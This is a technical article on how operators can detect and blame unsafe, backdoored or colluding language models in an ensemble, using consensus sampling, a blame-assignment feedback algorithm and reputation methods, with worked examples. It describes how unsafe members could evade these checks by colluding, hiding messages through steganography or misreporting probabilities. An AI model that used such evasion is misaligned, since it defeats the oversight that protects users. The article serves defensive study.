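# Identifying unsafe models in an ensemble: feedback algorithms and how their accuracy is measured

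## What it means to find an unsafe model in an ensemble

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models whose outputs or output probabilities a system combines into one answer. Each model is a member, and a member that also exchanges messages or uses tools is an agent. *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (International Business Times, 2026) covers a report by the technology vendor F5, which found that organizations run seven models on average and that 52% chain or orchestrate more than one. Chaining models does not make an ensemble, so the share that merge answers is presumably lower. A clearer example is Model Council, a research mode that the AI search company Perplexity introduced in early 2026, which runs a user's query on three different models at the same time, according to the trade outlet CIOL.

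An ensemble can improve accuracy because the other members may outvote one member's error. It can also protect against a member that someone has tampered with or that developed unintended behavior in training. An operator who suspects that the ensemble contains such a member then has to identify it.

### Safe, unsafe and Byzantine members

Almost every generative model has some chance of producing a harmful output, so safety is a matter of degree. A member of the ensemble is safe if its rate of unsafe outputs stays within the limit the system tolerates, and unsafe if it exceeds that limit, whether through a fault or by design. A Byzantine member may behave in any way. For example, it can give good answers for months, report false probabilities, or coordinate with other members. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed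 in 1982 for computers that must agree while some of them send false messages.

Researchers define unsafe and faulty members differently. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as Byzantine if it is faulty, meaning it follows the protocol but gets answers wrong, or adversarial, meaning it ignores the protocol. It assumes that the other agents cannot tell these two kinds apart. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains the published algorithm closest to this topic. It treats every unsafe member as fully under an adversary's control. A safe member need only have some positive probability of giving a safe response, which is a weaker condition than the word "safe" suggests.

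The difference between a fault and an attack matters a good deal for identification. A faulty member tends to repeat its errors, so evidence against it accumulates, but a Byzantine member can make errors infrequently, or only on the prompts where they do the most damage.

It is also much easier to detect that some member is unsafe than to identify which one. If two members give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Faulty machines were easier to identify in classical fault-tolerant computing, because identical programs with identical inputs should return identical results, and a machine that returns something else is faulty. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents built on language models lack this property because their outputs are random draws and their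 reasoning is opaque. Two safe members will therefore differ on many prompts by chance.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which studies agents that pass each other internal states instead of text, notes that an honest specialist can look like an outlier when it alone has seen some piece of evidence. Agreement is also poor evidence of reliability. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Using the vote to identify bad members would sometimes have flagged the only model that was right.

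Some systems therefore limit the damage from unsafe models without identifying them. In the protocol of Lee and colleagues, each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to F of those that score below its own, and rewrites its answer using the rest. F is the assumed maximum number of Byzantine neighbours. The filter may drop an agent in one round and readmit it in the next, and the protocol keeps no list of suspected agents.

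### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025; revised 2026) makes the most careful argument for working without identifying which models are unsafe. It addresses harms such as steganography (hiding a secret message in ordinary text or images) and security holes that a model plants in otherwise working code. Results from cryptography and computability theory show that no overseer, however capable, can reliably detect such harms from the output alone.

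Their method uses probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response. This also works for a response written by a different model. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, said that a person could not look at a picture of a cat and state the probability of having drawn exactly that cat. For two AI systems, we can compute the probability that each would produce a given response, and a large gap between the two probabilities is a warning.

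The algorithm takes k members, the number s of them that the operator assumes to be safe, and a limit R on the number of attempts. It runs on each prompt.

1. Pick one of the k members at random and draw a candidate response from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k members gives to this candidate, and sort the k numbers from smallest to largest.
3. Divide the mean of the s smallest by the mean of all k, and accept the candidate with a probability equal to that ratio.
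4. After a rejection, start again with a fresh draw. After R rejections, abstain, which means returning no answer.

The ratio is at most one. It is close to one when the members give the candidate similar probabilities, and close to zero when only a few of them would have produced it. Suppose there are three members, two of which we assume are safe, and the prompt has only three possible answers, of which C is harmful.

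| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (safe) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Member 2 (safe) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Member 3 (unsafe) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the two smallest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean of all three | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A third of all draws produce C, and the algorithm rejects every one of them. It accepts A or B six times in ten.

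The proof of the general guarantee is short. Write f(y) for the mean of all k probabilities of a response y, and g(y) for the mean of the s smallest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it delivers y with probability exactly g(y). Once an unsafe member's probability for y lies above the s smallest, raising it further achieves nothing: the algorithm draws y more often and accepts it less often, and the two effects cancel. Now g(y) cannot exceed the mean probability that any particular group of s members gives to y, and that includes the s safest members. Adding up over all unsafe responses and over at most R rounds gives the result:

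risk of the ensemble ≤ R × (mean risk of the safest s members)

Risk here means the probability of an unsafe output. The bound holds for every prompt and any set of outputs one might call unsafe, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the members' distributions overlap. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap with Z, the sum of g(y) over all possible responses, which is the chance that a single round accepts a response. Z is 1 when all members have the same distribution and falls towards 0 as the distributions overlap less. Since the rounds are independent, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the table Z is 0.4, so with R = 5 the ensemble abstains on 7.8% of attempts at this prompt.

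If safe members are in the majority and overlap with each other, unsafe members cannot reduce Z to zero. When two of three members are safe, their overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If this overlap is at least 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1 and the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R. This limit is 35% for R = 10 and about 0.5% for R = 50, but at R = 50 the risk bound is fifty times the safe members' own risk.

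Whether a multiplier that large is tolerable depends on the harm. Kalai estimates that today's models have perhaps a 5% chance of falling to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, and ten times that is too high to offer useful protection. A well-behaved model should produce a hidden message or a planted vulnerability with an exponentially small probability, which stays tiny even when multiplied by fifty. The method also suits backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behavior, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s members.

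None of this requires identifying the unsafe members. The s smallest probabilities can belong to different members for each candidate, so falling outside that group doesn't show that a member is unsafe. Kalai and colleagues also show that one can reproduce the algorithm's output exactly by drawing R candidates from the safe members alone and letting the unsafe members affect only a single number between 1 and R + 1, which selects one candidate or none. The unsafe members' influence on a response is therefore at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or under six bits for R = 50. Any rule that abstains less often than this one has a worse worst-case bound on risk.

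### Why operators want names anyway

The obvious drawback is abstention. In tests by Cui and colleagues, consensus sampling returned no answer 71.79% of the time when unsafe members were in the minority, and 82.95% of the time when they colluded. These tests were simulations. The safe members' probabilities came from three Qwen models run on two sets of harmful prompts, and the unsafe members' were perturbed versions of those, so the exact rates are a poor guide to any real deployment. Frequent abstention is still believable, because small differences in style can compound over a long response. Earlier experiments by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, whose work on copyright protection inspired consensus sampling, also found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. Abstention should be less frequent for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs. But an ensemble that has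 to write programs or help with diagnoses is close to failing if it doesn't answer most prompts.

An operator can make abstentions less frequent by accepting more risk. One way is to raise R. Another is to multiply the acceptance ratio by 2^L (capped at one), which multiplies the risk bound by the same factor. Reliable Consensus Sampling, an alternative proposed by Cui and colleagues, never abstains. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected candidates.

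Correct identification would restore the answers without that trade-off. If the operator removes Member 3 from the example above and runs the algorithm on the other two with s = 2, the algorithm accepts the first draw every time, and its risk is the mean risk of two safe members. But a false identification can leave the operator worse off than no identification. If the operator removes Member 1 by mistake and keeps s = 2, half of all responses are the harmful answer C. Lowering s to 1 as a precaution makes the algorithm abstain on the remaining pair every time.

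Another reason is that the guarantee covers one prompt, while risk accumulates over repeated calls. If the safe members' mean risk is one in a million and R is 50, the bound is one in 20,000 per response, which allows an expected 0.5 unsafe outputs over 10,000 responses. The leakage bound grows in the same way, to about seven kilobytes over those 10,000 responses, more than enough for passwords and cryptographic keys. These are worst cases, but as Cui and colleagues observe, an unchanged group facing the same kinds of task carries the same risk indefinitely, because neither sampling algorithm uses what happened on earlier prompts.

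The operator must also supply s, the assumed number of safe members, and the algorithm does not check it. Cui and colleagues set s just above half the group and state that this value does not reflect how many members are really safe. If fewer than s members are safe, the "safest s" include an unsafe one. If s = 2 and one of those two always produces harmful output, their mean risk is at least one half, so for any R of 2 or more the bound no longer rules anything out. The number of safe members can also change after deployment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that the share of compromised agents may grow as an infectious jailbreak spreads between them, whereas the classical theory assumes a fixed, known number.

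Adding models to the ensemble helps less than it seems to, because models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time on average, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 draws were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Both papers measured wrong answers rather than unsafe ones, so their results apply to s only by analogy. Jailbreaks that work on many models at once are more directly relevant, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that consensus sampling offers little protection against them.

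An unsafe member that stays in the ensemble can also do harm without getting any bad output through. If Member 3 in the example had copied Member 1, Z would have been 0.9, and five rounds would have ended in abstention in about 0.001% of attempts. By putting all its probability on C, Member 3 raises that to 7.8%. The effect can be far worse when agents must reach agreement by exchanging messages. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of language-model agents tried to settle on one number this way, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make their success rate collapse.

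### What an identifier can see

The methods an operator can use to identify an unsafe model depend mostly on access. Output probabilities allow the finest comparison because they show how strongly each model supports a response written by another, but they are getting harder to obtain from commercial services. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's forum, a user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. These are users' accounts, not official documentation, but they fit the concession by Cui and colleagues that many services are black boxes. As a workaround, Cui and colleagues suggest having each model score how strongly it supports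 each candidate response.

A score of that kind is easier to fake than a probability, because next-token probabilities must sum to one, which an operator can check. A member that claims a high probability for one response also has less left for the others. Kalai and colleagues still warn that their analysis does not cover an adversary that can misreport its distribution. If blame is assigned later, Cui and colleagues also require that a member can neither deny nor alter the probabilities it reported earlier, and that no member can impersonate another. They leave the cryptographic design for this to future work.

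An identifier that sees only outputs, like a customer querying several commercial models, can compare the answers and track which models disagree with the rest and how often. Agents that work together also send each other messages, which may contain reasoning, claims of confidence and attempts to persuade. Activations, the numbers inside a network while it processes text, might reveal a compromise that doesn't show in the messages, but only someone who runs the model can record them. Transcripts, the full records of runs including tool calls, are usually used after a failure to find the agent and the step that caused it.

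### Where the verdicts come from

Most methods also need feedback, meaning a verdict on whether a delivered output was safe or correct. The person, model or test that gives the verdict is the evaluator. Cui and colleagues treat safety as undetermined until an evaluator applies a particular method to a particular prompt. They also allow the verdict to arrive long after delivery, which is realistic for code because someone may discover a security hole months later.

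Tests with known answers give the most reliable verdicts, but they exist for only some tasks. For other tasks, people or other models have to judge the outputs, and these judges can also fail. *RoPoLL* (2026) studies panels of language models as judges and treats combining their scores as a robust statistics problem, in which some judges fail naturally and others on purpose. It leaves correlation between judges to future work. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) studies networks where outside evaluators score the outputs, and compares a malicious evaluator to a Byzantine worker. Its remedy draws on rules such as the median and the trimmed mean, which a few extreme scores cannot move far. An operator who relies on judges therefore has to consider that the judges, as well as the models they score, may be unsafe.

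A member's verdict on itself is the least trustworthy. Lee and colleagues compared their protocol, in which the receiving agent computes the score, with an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence. They used seven agents: four strong, two weak and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the self-reported scores lowered the group's average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. With scores computed by the receiver, it was 69.5%. The test was small, but a fall of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

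A verdict, even an honest and correct one, is about an output, but identifying an unsafe model requires a conclusion about a member of the ensemble. The link between the two is especially indirect in consensus sampling, because one member generated the response and the algorithm delivered it only after weighing the probabilities that all the members gave it. The feedback algorithm of Cui and colleagues blames the member that gave the unsafe output the highest probability, which may not be the member that generated it.

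## Blaming a member for one unsafe output from the models' probabilities

The feedback algorithm in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* works on top of Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS), the alternative that never abstains. RCS determines which responses reach the user, and so which unsafe responses an evaluator can judge. This selection affects the accuracy of the blame about as much as the blaming rule does.

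### Reliable Consensus Sampling

RCS draws and tests candidates as consensus sampling does, but it stores each rejected candidate and its acceptance ratio in a buffer. If R rounds pass without an acceptance, RCS picks a response from the buffer. Cui and colleagues call this the trace phase.

1. Sort the buffer by acceptance ratio and shortlist the s candidates with the highest ratios, or the whole buffer if R is smaller than s.
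2. For each candidate on the shortlist, add up the k − s largest probabilities that the members gave it.
3. Return the candidate with the largest sum.

The sum protects against collusion. Unsafe members can lower the acceptance ratio of a good response by giving it almost no probability. If the safe members are in the majority, the k − s largest probabilities of such a response all come from safe members, so the sum leaves out the values that the unsafe members pushed down. But if all k − s unsafe members put their whole probability on one harmful response, its sum is k − s, the highest possible, and only the shortlist can keep that response from the user.

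In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 5 abstains on 7.8% of attempts and never returns the harmful answer C. RCS sends those attempts to the trace phase. A and B each have a ratio of 0.6 and a largest probability of 0.6, while C has a ratio of 0 and a largest probability of 1. RCS therefore returns C whenever C is on the shortlist, which requires at least four draws of C in the five rounds. The 7.8% of abstentions thus become 5.7% good answers and 2.1% harmful ones. With R = 2, the shortlist contains the whole buffer, and RCS returns C on 29% of attempts, only slightly better than the 33% from picking a member at random.

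The simulations show a similar trade-off. Cui and colleagues report a safe rate, the share of runs that end with a response from a safe member. When unsafe members were in the minority, the safe rate was 20.39% for consensus sampling and 82.88% for RCS. When they colluded, it was 1.45% and 67.90%. Much of RCS's gain comes from counting every abstention as a failure. If we subtract abstentions from the failures, unsafe members supplied the response in 7.8% of consensus sampling runs and 17.1% of RCS runs, or 15.6% and 32.1% under collusion. So RCS let through about twice as many responses from unsafe members, although some of those responses may have been harmless.

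An operator can also choose a middle option, such as having the algorithm flip a coin after R rejections to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase. In the example with R = 5, this would give 3.9% abstention and 1.0% harmful answers.

### The risk bound when members barely overlap

Cui and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of RCS:

risk of RCS ≤ R × (mean risk of the safest s members) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

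The first term is the bound for consensus sampling. In the second, Z is the overlap between the members, (1 − Z)^R is the chance of reaching the trace phase, and ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns an unsafe response.

The proof treats the second term as negligible because Z is greater than zero and R grows with a security parameter λ, so (1 − Z)^R shrinks towards zero. This holds as R grows without limit, but real systems run a limited number of rounds. The experiments set R to λ + 1, and under collusion the safe rate peaked at λ = 8, which is nine rounds. If Z is 0.001, then (1 − Z)^9 is 0.99. Nearly every response then comes from the trace phase, and the bound is little more than ρ, for which the proof gives no limit below one.

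Running more rounds shrinks (1 − Z)^R but increases the first term. At Z = 0.001, it takes about 4,600 rounds to bring (1 − Z)^R below 1%, and the first term then multiplies the safe members' risk by 4,600. The final form of the guarantee also assumes that R is no larger than the number of members, so an ensemble of 100 models with this overlap could run at most 100 rounds and would still reach the trace phase 90% of the time.

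Cui and colleagues' results suggest that the second term matters. Consensus sampling abstained in most of their runs, and RCS uses the same acceptance test, so RCS must have entered the trace phase about as often.

Overlap can be even smaller than in these examples. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the open model Qwen3-8B on data from two sources. Both copies learned to end a response with a joke, and each learned to begin with its own prefix, "Eagle:" or "Topaz:". Consensus sampling rejected all 64 attempts at each of the 64 requests, so it abstained on every request. Given these 4,096 rejections, the average overlap was very likely below 0.001, although the models shared a base and had learned nearly the same behavior. RCS would have answered all 64 requests, and almost every answer would have started with one of the two unwanted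 prefixes.

The result depends heavily on the setting. When Narang and colleagues gave the two sources hidden preferences for pandas or eagles instead of visible prefixes, consensus sampling rarely abstained. Long responses also don't always eliminate overlap. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to continue in whatever style the first half of a text has set, even if it would have begun differently.

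Comparing the models token by token avoids much of the problem. Narang and colleagues built a decoder that takes the smallest probability any model gives to each possible next token and rescales these to sum to one. The decoder kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses and produced neither prefix in any of them. Because it rescales at every token, the risk bound for consensus sampling no longer applies in its original form.

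### The feedback algorithm line by line

The December 2025 preprint of *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* gives the feedback algorithm, F-RCS, in 13 lines of pseudo-code, summarized below.

1. When a prompt arrives, use a function F, which stores the lessons of past verdicts, to choose a member to leave out.
2. Run RCS on the remaining members, with the same s and R as before.
3. Collect the probability that each member gave to the delivered response.
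4. Find the member with the highest of these probabilities and record it together with the prompt and the response.
5. Return the response to the user.
6. If an evaluator later judges the output unsafe, update F so that it leaves out the recorded member on similar tasks.

Cui and colleagues explain the idea by analogy with quantum mechanics. In the analogy, a model is in a superposition of a safe and an unsafe state until an evaluation collapses it into one of them, and the models that gave the output a high probability are "entangled" with those that gave it a low one. F-RCS calculates no quantum amplitudes and runs on ordinary computers. It names a member by finding the largest of at most k numbers.

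The pseudo-code also implements only part of the analogy. According to the theory, an unsafe verdict should reduce the weight of every model that gave the output a high probability and raise the weight of those that gave it a low one. F-RCS only removes the model that gave it the highest probability. The text also mentions the model that gave it the lowest probability, but the record omits that model and no later step uses it.

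The text and the pseudo-code also use the symbol |φ_r⟩ differently. In the text it is the model that generated the response, while in the pseudo-code it is the model that F leaves out before sampling. The pseudo-code then has the evaluator judge |φ_r⟩, which taken literally means judging a model that took no part in the response. Presumably the evaluator is meant to judge the response itself.

Cui and colleagues leave other choices open, such as how to decide that two tasks are similar, whether a single verdict is enough to exclude a member, and whether an excluded member can return. Safe verdicts have no effect, so a member can't make up for one unsafe output with any number of safe ones. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: ACL 2026* in July, with a link to public code, where anyone implementing F-RCS can check the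 open choices.

### A worked example

Suppose an ensemble has five members. The first three are safe and the last two collude. RCS delivers a response that an evaluator later judges unsafe. The members' probabilities for that response were 0.02, 0.01, 0.015, 0.30 and 0.25.

F-RCS blames the fourth member, which has a 0.595 chance of having generated the response. RCS picks each member equally often, so a member's chance of being the source is the probability it assigns to the response divided by the sum of all five members' probabilities.

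| Member | Probability of the response | Chance of being the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (safe) | 0.02 | 3.4% |
| 2 (safe) | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| 3 (safe) | 0.015 | 2.5% |
| 4 (unsafe) | 0.30 | 50.4% |
| 5 (unsafe) | 0.25 | 42.0% |

Neither the acceptance test nor the trace phase changes these chances, because both depend on the response and not on which model produced it.

The fourth and fifth members have nearly equal probabilities, which together make up 92% of the total, so the evidence against the pair is much stronger than the evidence against either one. F-RCS ignores this and excludes only the fourth member from similar tasks. The theory section proposes lowering the weight of every member with a high probability, which would have reduced the weight of both. If a similar unsafe output gets through later and receives a verdict, the fifth member will probably have the highest remaining probability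 and be blamed then.

Excluding the fourth member also does not make this response less likely to be accepted in a single round. With s = 3, that probability is the mean of the three smallest probabilities, 0.015, both before and after the exclusion. It would stay the same if the operator removed the fifth member as well. In general, removing a member while keeping s fixed cannot reduce the mean of the s smallest probabilities, so it cannot make any unsafe response less likely to be accepted in a single round.

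A correct exclusion helps indirectly. Good responses that the excluded member had been suppressing pass more easily, so RCS needs the trace phase less often. The excluded member also stops adding candidates to the buffer.

### How often a safe member takes the blame

Neither Cui and colleagues nor Kalai and colleagues calculate how often this rule would blame a safe member, so the following derivation is new. It assumes that every member reports the probabilities it actually samples from.

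Start with the simplest ensemble, which picks a member at random and delivers whatever that member writes. The chance that it delivers a particular response y is the mean of the members' probabilities for y. If the rule blames member i for y, then member i gave y the highest probability. A mean can never exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so the chance of delivering y is at most p_i(y), the probability that member i gave it. Adding this up over all the unsafe responses for which member i has the highest probability gives:

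chance per draw of an unsafe output blamed on member i ≤ p_i(U)

Here p_i(U) is member i's risk, the total probability it gives to unsafe responses. RCS draws up to R candidates, and any response it delivers is one of them, so the chance is at most R × p_i(U), whether the response passes the acceptance test or comes from the trace phase. The same limit holds for consensus sampling.

If a member's risk is one in a million and R = 9, the limit is nine in a million per prompt. Over 10,000 prompts, the expected number of unsafe outputs blamed on that member is at most 0.09.

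This guarantee is useful because it holds whatever the other members output. Unsafe members can't get a safe member blamed more often than the limit allows, however well they coordinate their responses, unless they report false probabilities.

### Why the bound does not secure precision

The bound limits how often the rule blames a safe member, but an operator who is about to exclude a member needs to know how likely it is that the blamed member is unsafe. Precision, the share of blamed members that are unsafe, can be zero even when the bound holds.

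Consider two safe members, A and B, and an unsafe member C, with s = 2. The operator tolerates a risk of up to 2%. Two responses, y1 and y2, are unsafe.

| | A (safe) | B (safe) | C (unsafe) | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.56 |

C's risk is about 50%, and A's is 1%. Almost all of C's unsafe outputs are y1, which consensus sampling never accepts because neither A nor B ever outputs it. Consensus sampling accepts y2 more than half the time, and A gives y2 the highest probability. The rule therefore blames A for every unsafe output that passes the test, so the operator excludes A, a safe member, and keeps C.

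The bound still holds, since a round accepts y2 with probability 0.003, well below A's risk of 0.01. The rule even selects the most likely source, since there is a 62.5% chance that A wrote a given y2. But consensus sampling removes the outputs that would show that C is unsafe. Several members might have written the remaining responses, so these provide little information about which member is unsafe.

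The trace phase changes the result. With k = 3 and s = 2, the sum in the trace phase is the largest probability, which strongly favors y1. Suppose R = 2 and the members spread the rest of their probability over thousands of safe responses, none shared by two members. RCS then delivers y1 on about 30% of prompts and y2 on about 1%. Since the rule blames C for y1, 97% of the blame now falls on the right member, but only because RCS has delivered the harmful response to almost a third of users.

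A larger R makes y1 less likely to be output, provided the safe candidates have acceptance ratios even slightly above zero. With nine rounds, y1 would then have to appear in at least eight to make the shortlist. If the ratios are all zero, the shortlist is arbitrary, and y1 is output about as often as before. Either way, the rule's precision depends on which harmful responses RCS fails to stop. This may help explain why Cui and colleagues measured a precision of around 90% in simulations where the trace phase must have supplied most of the responses.

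An operator could get the same evidence in a better way by having an evaluator judge the rejected candidates, which RCS already keeps in its buffer, as well as the delivered response. In the example, y1 makes up 97% of all unsafe draws, so the rule would blame C 97% of the time without any user seeing y1. The evaluator would have to give up to R verdicts per prompt instead of one. The bound of R × p_i(U) would still limit the expected number of times the rule blames a safe member on each prompt.

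### Hidden messages in images

An evaluator can only judge harms that are visible in the output. Kalai and colleagues tested a hidden harm. They used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens, to produce pictures for 30 short prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources generated ordinary images. The third used Or Zamir's 2024 steganography scheme to hide a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each picture. These pictures looked ordinary, but a decoder with the right key recovered the full number from all 150 of them.

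Picking a source at random would deliver a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 delivered none in 30 prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 12% for its true rate. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

The probabilities explain this result. The third source assigned its own image a probability of one, while the ordinary model assigned that image a probability extremely close to zero, so the acceptance ratio was practically zero. For an ordinary image, both ordinary sources assigned the same small probability and the third assigned zero, which makes the ratio three quarters. One round should then accept an image half the time, and the expected abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The measured rates match these within the error of a 30-prompt test.

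If F-RCS had been told that one of the rejected images was unsafe, it would have blamed the third source every time. So probabilities can expose a source whose outputs look safe. But Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, because they set the third source's probability to one. To anyone without the key, Zamir's scheme produces images with the same distribution as the ordinary model. If a source reported the ordinary model's probabilities instead of its own, there would be no difference for F-RCS to detect.

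Kalai and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the size of the gap could vary. The outputs were strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose every bit by a fair coin toss, and another set each bit to 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source set the bits at some secret positions to spell out a message. An output was unsafe if it contained the message at those positions, so a safe source could also produce an unsafe output by chance.

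With m hidden bits, the unsafe source gives each of these outputs 2^m times the probability that a fair coin would. We can use this ratio to calculate how strong the evidence is and how often it would appear. The table treats both safe sources as fair coins.

| Hidden bits | Chance that the unsafe source wrote a given unsafe output | Share of delivered outputs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
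| 4 | 89% | 12% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

The blaming rule does very well here because the unsafe source gives practically every unsafe output the highest probability. The rule therefore blames that source even when a safe source wrote the message by chance. In the case with A, B and C, by contrast, a safe member gave the delivered unsafe output the highest probability.

With 16 hidden bits, a single unsafe output identifies its source almost with certainty, but only about one delivered output in 33,000 is unsafe. The acceptance test and the blaming rule both rely on the gap between the models' probabilities, so the better the test works, the fewer unsafe outputs are available for assigning blame. Judging the rejected candidates would help when the harm is visible, but it would not reveal a hidden message unless the evaluator had the key. Without the key, the operator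 would have to treat the gap itself as the warning.

### When the members' own probabilities are missing

The methods so far require the probability that each member gives to a response written by another, which many commercial services don't provide. One alternative is to estimate these probabilities with models trained to imitate the members. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, which identifies the model family that produced a text. It adapts a single open language model to imitate each family in turn, then compares how likely the text is under each imitation. This is close to the F-RCS rule, but with learned probabilities instead of reported ones.

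Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on texts from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. It identified the right family 99.7% of the time when the kinds of text and the model versions matched its training data. Accuracy fell to 98.0% on new kinds of text, 84.3% on new model versions and 74.3% when both changed. An operator whose suppliers update their models every few months will probably see accuracy closer to the lower figures unless someone retrains the stand-ins.

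ATLAS also has a narrower aim than F-RCS. It identifies a model's family, so it isn't designed to distinguish two members of the same family, or a tampered copy from the original. Even perfect attribution would only show which member wrote a response, and in the example with A, B and C, a safe member was the most likely to have written the accepted unsafe output.

ATLAS compares the families at each token and limits how much any one token can count, and this part of its design is relevant to the blaming rule. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so without such a limit a single token can decide which member comes out highest. Suppose that one member gives 299 tokens of a 300-token response a probability 1% higher than another member does, but gives the remaining token only a hundredth of the other's probability. The second member's total is then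 about five times as high, but ATLAS would favor the first.

The limit makes sense for stand-ins, whose probabilities are approximate and sometimes badly wrong on a single token. With the members' true probabilities, the factor of five is real evidence, and an operator should keep it. The limit could also hide an attack. A tampered coding model may write the same program as the others except for one function call that opens a security hole, and its probability for that call may be the only evidence that distinguishes it from them.

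## Adding up feedback over many queries

F-RCS can exclude a member after a single unsafe verdict, even when that member is safe. An operator who records verdicts over many queries can wait for a pattern before excluding a member. The simplest methods for this come from online learning theory, which studies how to combine predictions from several sources, called experts, when nobody knows in advance which are good.

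### Counting each member's mistakes

The halving algorithm handles yes-or-no questions when the operator learns the true answer after each round. The ensemble returns the majority answer of its remaining members, and the operator then removes every member that was wrong. If at least one member never makes a mistake, an ensemble of n members makes at most log₂ n mistakes in total.

*CS5275 Lecture 6*, lecture notes from the National University of Singapore, gives the proof. Whenever the ensemble is wrong, at least half of its remaining members were wrong, and the operator removes them. After m mistakes, at most n/2^m members are left. The perfect member is always among them, so n/2^m is at least one and m is at most log₂ n. An ensemble of ten can therefore make at most three mistakes, even if nine members collude. The halving algorithm needs only one perfect member because the evaluator correctly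 judges every answer, whereas consensus sampling needs several safe members because it has only the members' own probabilities to work with.

Halving is far too strict for identifying unsafe members. A member that is wrong 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being removed within 100 queries. If no member is perfect, halving eventually removes them all.

The weighted majority algorithm replaces removal with a penalty. Every member starts with a weight of 1, the ensemble returns the answer with the larger total weight behind it, and each wrong member's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε. For ε up to one half, the bound becomes:

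mistakes of the ensemble ≤ (2 ln n)/ε + 2(1 + ε) × (mistakes of the best member)

The bound comes from comparing two limits on the total weight, which starts at n. Each time the ensemble errs, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total is multiplied by at most 1 − ε/2. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best member, which is (1 − ε) raised to the number of mistakes that member has made. With ten members, ε = 0.25 and a best member that makes 20 mistakes, the ensemble makes at most 68, however many questions it answers. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) show in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that algorithms from many fields are versions of this update.

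The bound applies to the ensemble's accuracy and does not guarantee that unsafe members are identified. A member's weight depends only on how many errors it has made, so a weak model and a sabotaged one with equal error counts have equal weights. A member that plants a security hole in one program out of a thousand keeps nearly all of its weight. The algorithm also requires a verdict on every member's answer, while F-RCS requires one only on the delivered response. With ten members writing programs, each prompt requires ten code reviews.

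### Beta reputation

A weight also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, addressed this for online marketplaces such as eBay. They treat each participant as having an unknown probability of good conduct and use the verdicts to estimate it. After r good and s bad verdicts, the estimate is:

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

A new member's score starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 after seven good verdicts and one bad one. The full result is a beta distribution, whose width shows how uncertain the estimate is. A new member and a member with 50 good and 50 bad verdicts both score 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the new member and 0.05 for the other. Verdicts can also be fractions, and Jøsang and Ismail let feedback on valuable transactions count for more. An operator could likewise give more weight to verdicts on prompts where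 an unsafe answer would do serious damage.

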